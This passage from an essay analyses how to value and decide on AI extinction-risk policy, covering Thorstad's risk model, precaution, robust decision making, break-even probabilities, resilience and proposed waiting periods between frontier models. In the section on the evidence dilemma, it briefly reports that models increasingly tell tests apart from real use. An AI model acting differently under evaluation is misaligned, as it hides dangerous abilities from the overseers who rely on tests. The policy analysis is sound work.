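Astronomical figures also assume that humanity would have a very long future if it survived AI. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this assumption fits badly with the belief that existential risk is high. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

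v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century, v, and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it. Together these come to

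v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The benefit of reducing the risk is the extra chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving:

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

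Gowers's reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, so its value is 0.001 × v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is 0.005v, or half a year of human existence. With Kosonen's population, it comes to about 69 million lives, which is more than the eight million Gowers counts but far fewer than the 137 billion that a million-year future would add. If the risk were 0.2%, the same reduction would be worth a hundred times as much. So the higher we expect the risk to be in later centuries, the weaker the case for reducing it in this one.

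Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. Removing a tenth of the risk in *every* century is worth only five-ninths of v. He finds that the most plausible way to get an astronomical figure while keeping the present risk at 20% is to assume that the danger will soon pass. People often trace this "time of perils" hypothesis to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls.

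| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Reducing the risk now is very valuable only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

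Thorstad thinks the reasons to expect the risk to fall are too weak. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology, and others hope it will become more united. Thorstad replies to the hope for unity that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a government that cared about all of humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries, and at most twenty times the reason to reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send them towards it.

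Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself will end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. If so, the arrival of superintelligence might be a single dangerous transition, and surviving it could secure an enormous future. But this would also make AI much more valuable if it went well, so companies could cite the same assumption as a reason to keep building it.

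*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Even modest uncertainty about future risk can greatly change the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives a 1% chance to the scenario in the bottom-left cell of the table, where the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times what it would be worth if they were certain that the risk would never fall.

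If she keeps adding better futures, she faces the mugger's problem again. If she also gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a future in which the risk falls to one in a trillion per century, that possibility alone adds about 16v. Most of her reason for acting would then come from a future she considers almost impossible.

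## How to decide when no probability can be trusted

A government that distrusts every estimate of p(doom) still has to decide whether to license AI models, pay for safety research or leave companies alone. It faces deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can justify any single set of probabilities. Economists, lawyers and planners have proposed several rules for such cases, mostly with climate change in mind. Most of these rules still need a rough probability, although they are meant to work without a precise one.

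### Guarding against the worst case

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that this rules out every option, as Jonas's rule can. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a narrower version for catastrophes. He argued that regulators should take the expected loss seriously even when the chance of catastrophe is low, partly because politicians tend to delay spending on benefits that come much later. Regulators may also pay somewhat more than the expected loss, as people do when they buy insurance. When they have no idea of the probabilities, they can sometimes follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

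Suppose the worst outcome of building superintelligence is that everyone dies, and the worst outcome of a ban is that people stay as poor and ill as they are now. Under maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, the government should choose the ban even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. Someone who followed the same rule in daily life would never get into a car. Regulators therefore also have to ask what they would give up by eliminating the worst case.

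Delaying AI to avoid the worst case might sacrifice many lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Maximin gives these deaths no weight because the worst case is so much larger.

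Someone who counts them can still favour delay, as Amodei does in the same essay. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (six million deaths divided by eight billion people). Making that comparison requires a rough estimate of how much the delay would lower the chance, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

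### Doing acceptably in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making, in which they look for a plan that works acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. They used it with a water agency in Southern California that didn't know how climate change would affect its rainfall. The researchers ran the agency's plan through many simulated futures, looked for what the bad ones had in common, and then tested changes to the plan that might help in those futures.

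The table applies the idea to AI, with made-up scores out of 100 for how well each policy turns out.

| Policy | AI stays easy to control | AI slowly becomes hard to control | AI suddenly becomes hard to control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Compulsory testing and stronger defences | 85 | 65 | 10 |
| Ban on more powerful AI | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the threshold for an acceptable result is 60, testing is acceptable in two of the three futures, having no restrictions is acceptable in one, and the ban is acceptable in none. Lowering the threshold to 40 makes the ban acceptable in all three. The result also depends on how the planner divides up the futures. If the planner lists five ways AI could suddenly become hard to control as separate futures, testing is acceptable in only two out of seven.

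In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine whether this approach does without probabilities. A plan that works in most of the listed futures may appeal to us only because we assume that those futures are together quite likely. They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable plan instead of looking for the best robust one. They consider possible answers from decision theory and from voting theory, which can be applied by treating each model of the future somewhat like a voter.

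Robustness is also a better test for plans against water shortages than for plans against extinction. A plan that fails in two simulated futures out of a hundred may be excellent for a water agency, which can ration water and try again. But if everyone dies in those two futures, the planner will want to know how likely they are.

### When extreme outcomes dominate the sum

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) explained why rare extremes can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit calculation when probabilities have fat tails, meaning that they shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse.

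Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as we include worse outcomes. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the total would never exceed about $111 billion.

Money losses have a limit, because people can't lose more than everything they have. But in some standard economic formulas, the harm from losing each further dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" showed that if we combine such a formula with a fat enough tail, the expected harm is infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost any price to reduce it. He thought fat tails were hard to rule out, because scientists have too few observations of extreme events to learn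 how rare they are. He mentioned runaway computer systems among other threats whose worst cases might be comparable.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result depends on special assumptions. If the tail is somewhat thinner, or if there is a limit to how bad losing everything can be, the expected harm is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. People also don't act as if the harm were infinite, since they wouldn't pay an unlimited sum to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid impact. Treating the expected harm as infinite would be a form of fanaticism and would give no guidance on how to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI.

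Nordhaus's reply is convincing for AI if we count only people now alive, because the loss then can't exceed about eight billion lives. Weitzman's result is still a good reason not to drop a plausible model of AI risk just because it is extreme, since that model may account for most of the expected loss, as the brother's 20% did when his sister averaged their estimates.

### Effects nobody can foresee

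Even someone with a firm estimate of the risk may not know whether a policy will raise or lower it. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two such situations. In the first, a man helps a stranger across the road and delays a driver, who gets home later and perhaps conceives a different child. That child's descendants will affect the world for centuries. We have no more reason to expect these effects to be bad than good, so the man can ignore them when deciding whether to help.

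Deciding is harder when there are substantial reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving to an effective charity, which saves lives now but may also affect population size and many other things in ways that could be good or bad. Not knowing how to add up these effects doesn't mean they cancel out.

Starting a careful AI company is a similar case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has lowered the risk of extinction depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell.

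One response to cluelessness is to use a range of probabilities and prefer an option only if it comes out better across the whole range, but often no option does. The long-term effects of a ban, a subsidy or doing nothing could each turn out good or bad, so a government that followed this rule might never have a reason to choose any of them. Cluelessness is therefore a poor argument for leaving AI alone in particular, and a better argument for checking how a well-meant policy could backfire.

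### The probability at which a measure pays for itself

The minister considering a $10 billion precaution needed to judge only whether the risk was above 0.02%. Any measure that lowers the risk has a threshold of this kind. Write p for the chance of catastrophe, L for the loss if it happens, and f for the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. The measure then prevents an expected loss of p × f × L. If it costs C, it is worth buying when

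p > C / (fL)

The following figures are only illustrative. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each makes L equal to $8,000 trillion. American regulators value a life at more than ten times as much, and using their figure would lower every threshold in the table by the same factor.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even p if it removes 10% of the risk | Break-even p if it removes 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
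| $1 billion | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800 |
| $2 trillion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| $20 trillion | 2.5% | 25% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Both should support a $100 billion measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, as should someone who thinks the superforecaster's figure is ten times too high. The expert should narrowly support a $20 trillion measure with the same effect, while the superforecaster should firmly oppose it. A critic who puts the risk at one in a million should narrowly reject such a measure even at $1 billion. The dispute over the probability therefore matters a great deal for expensive measures but little for cheap ones, except to people who think the risk is almost zero.

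This calculation moves much of the argument from p to f, which is just as hard to estimate. Two people who agree that the risk is 3% will disagree about the $20 trillion measure if one thinks it removes 10% of the risk and the other thinks it removes 1%. The value of f can also be negative, for example if a ban in one country lets a more reckless company elsewhere take the lead. The ban then increases the risk, and no value of p would justify it.

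The cost of delay should also include lives. If a year's delay causes six million deaths, as assumed earlier, it costs $6 trillion before we count any lost income. If the delay would remove a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a p of 0.75%, which lies between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'.

### Policies for more than one future

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The other benefits of such a policy are enough to justify it, so its break-even probability is zero.

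The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives examples of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, which would make an attack with an engineered virus harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Governments could pay experts to look for security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids.

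A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Measures that cost nothing may remove very little of the risk. If the risk is 10% and they remove a hundredth of it, 9.9% remains. Their test would also exclude a measure that cost $1 billion more than its other benefits were worth, even if it removed a tenth of the risk and would therefore break even at a risk of 1 in 800,000.

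Narayanan and Kapoor might reject a measure for reasons other than its expected value, because they object to limits on freedom that reasonable people could reject. They think the case for an intervention should be stronger if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The restrictions are a good example of a harmful precaution, though encryption never posed a risk of human extinction.

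Some policies help in one future and do harm in another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI develops like earlier technologies, this would concentrate power and leave many products exposed to the same faults. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work, and recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition for now while being ready to change course.

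This advice is difficult to follow for open models, because no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, though a government can still stop later releases. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that do no harm if key assumptions prove wrong, and by that standard open release of the most powerful models is a weaker choice than DNA screening. Keeping those models secret has a practical problem too. They note that controls on nuclear weapons have relied on the difficulty of getting enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. If rivals can match the leading models within months, secrecy delays access to similar models only by months.

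Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation. They now describe AI as transformative and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but call resilience the most neglected defence, partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

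The case for resilience is strongest when the threat is people using AI to do harm. Someone who wants to release a virus needs materials and equipment, and a hospital with better software is harder to attack. It is less clear how much such defences would achieve against an AI far more capable than the people maintaining them. They would still help against weaker systems that attacked too early, and they would slow some routes to catastrophe. A defender of the risk argument therefore has good reason to support these defences without expecting them to be enough.

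### Acting too early or too late

Governments could also wait until they know more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. People with quite different views of the risk worked on the report, including Kapoor and Bommasani as writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

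Waiting won't necessarily produce clear evidence. Bengio and colleagues say models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study. They observe that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers by then had substantial evidence that smoking killed people, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is for the first rules to make companies produce and share the information that later rules will need.

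Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", including requirements to report failures and protection for whistleblowers. These are among the few regulations that critics and defenders can support for the same reason. They cost little and help a government find out whether it needs more drastic measures.

Waiting is valuable when useful information will arrive before the choice closes. Suppose a new way of training AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and would cause $100 billion of damage if it is. A ban would cost $1 billion a year for ten years, and a test will show in one year whether the method is dangerous. Imposing the full ban now would cost $10 billion, while never acting would cost $20 billion on average. Waiting for the test would cost $1.8 billion on average (0.2 × $9 billion), because the government would impose a nine-year ban only if the result was bad.

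That calculation assumes the danger will hold off until the result arrives. Let q be the chance that a dangerous method does its damage first. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then

0.2 × [9(1 − q) + 100q] = 1.8 + 18.2q

Waiting is better than the ten-year ban if q is below about 45%. But the government could also impose a one-year ban and renew it only if the test finds a danger. That costs $1 billion for certain and another $9 billion in one case out of five, or $2.8 billion on average. The renewable ban is better than waiting without a ban if q is above about 5.5%. Sunstein similarly advises paying something now to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later.

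The one-year ban is attractive only if the government would lift it and if testing can continue during it. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Governments often keep restrictions after the original reason has gone, and researchers may be able to learn about some dangers only by studying more powerful models, which a ban would keep them from building. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that engineers will get only one try at controlling a superhuman AI, the most important evidence will arrive too late to affect the decision.

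*Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to regulate AI well takes so long that governments may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Governments can hire inspectors and learn how to test models without committing to restrict anything, but a government that hasn't done so may be unable to act on a warning when it comes.

### A pause between one model and the next

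Amodei's November proposal would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building successors without human understanding, but he opposes stopping or pausing development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds.

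Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay freed staff to work on security and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Some of those fixes would be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

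In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. These are the median results.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

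The estimates assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The same group's model had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research in 2026. By the model's estimate, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

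Suppose automating white-collar work would add $6 trillion a year to the world economy, and the longer wait delayed this by four months. The wait would then cost about $2 trillion. If it removed 1% of the risk of extinction, it would break even at a p of 2.5%, and if it removed 10%, at 0.25%. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, whether the wait is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the risk testers could remove in those months.

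Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the new offer, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

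The image assumes that an edge is nearby, which critics deny, and that stopping is safe, which Amodei denies because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But it does show what a slowdown has to achieve. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead is much safer at a speed that lets her stop within 30 metres. If she can't see past the bonnet, driving at 50 only delays her reaching the edge. Similarly, a waiting period reduces the risk if testers can find a serious problem within the 14 or 90 days and the company would then hold the model back.

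Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to learn enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland supports the 90-day waiting period as a first step, but doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume research as slowly as competition allowed. If the necessary research takes many years, the waiting period will end long before it is finished.
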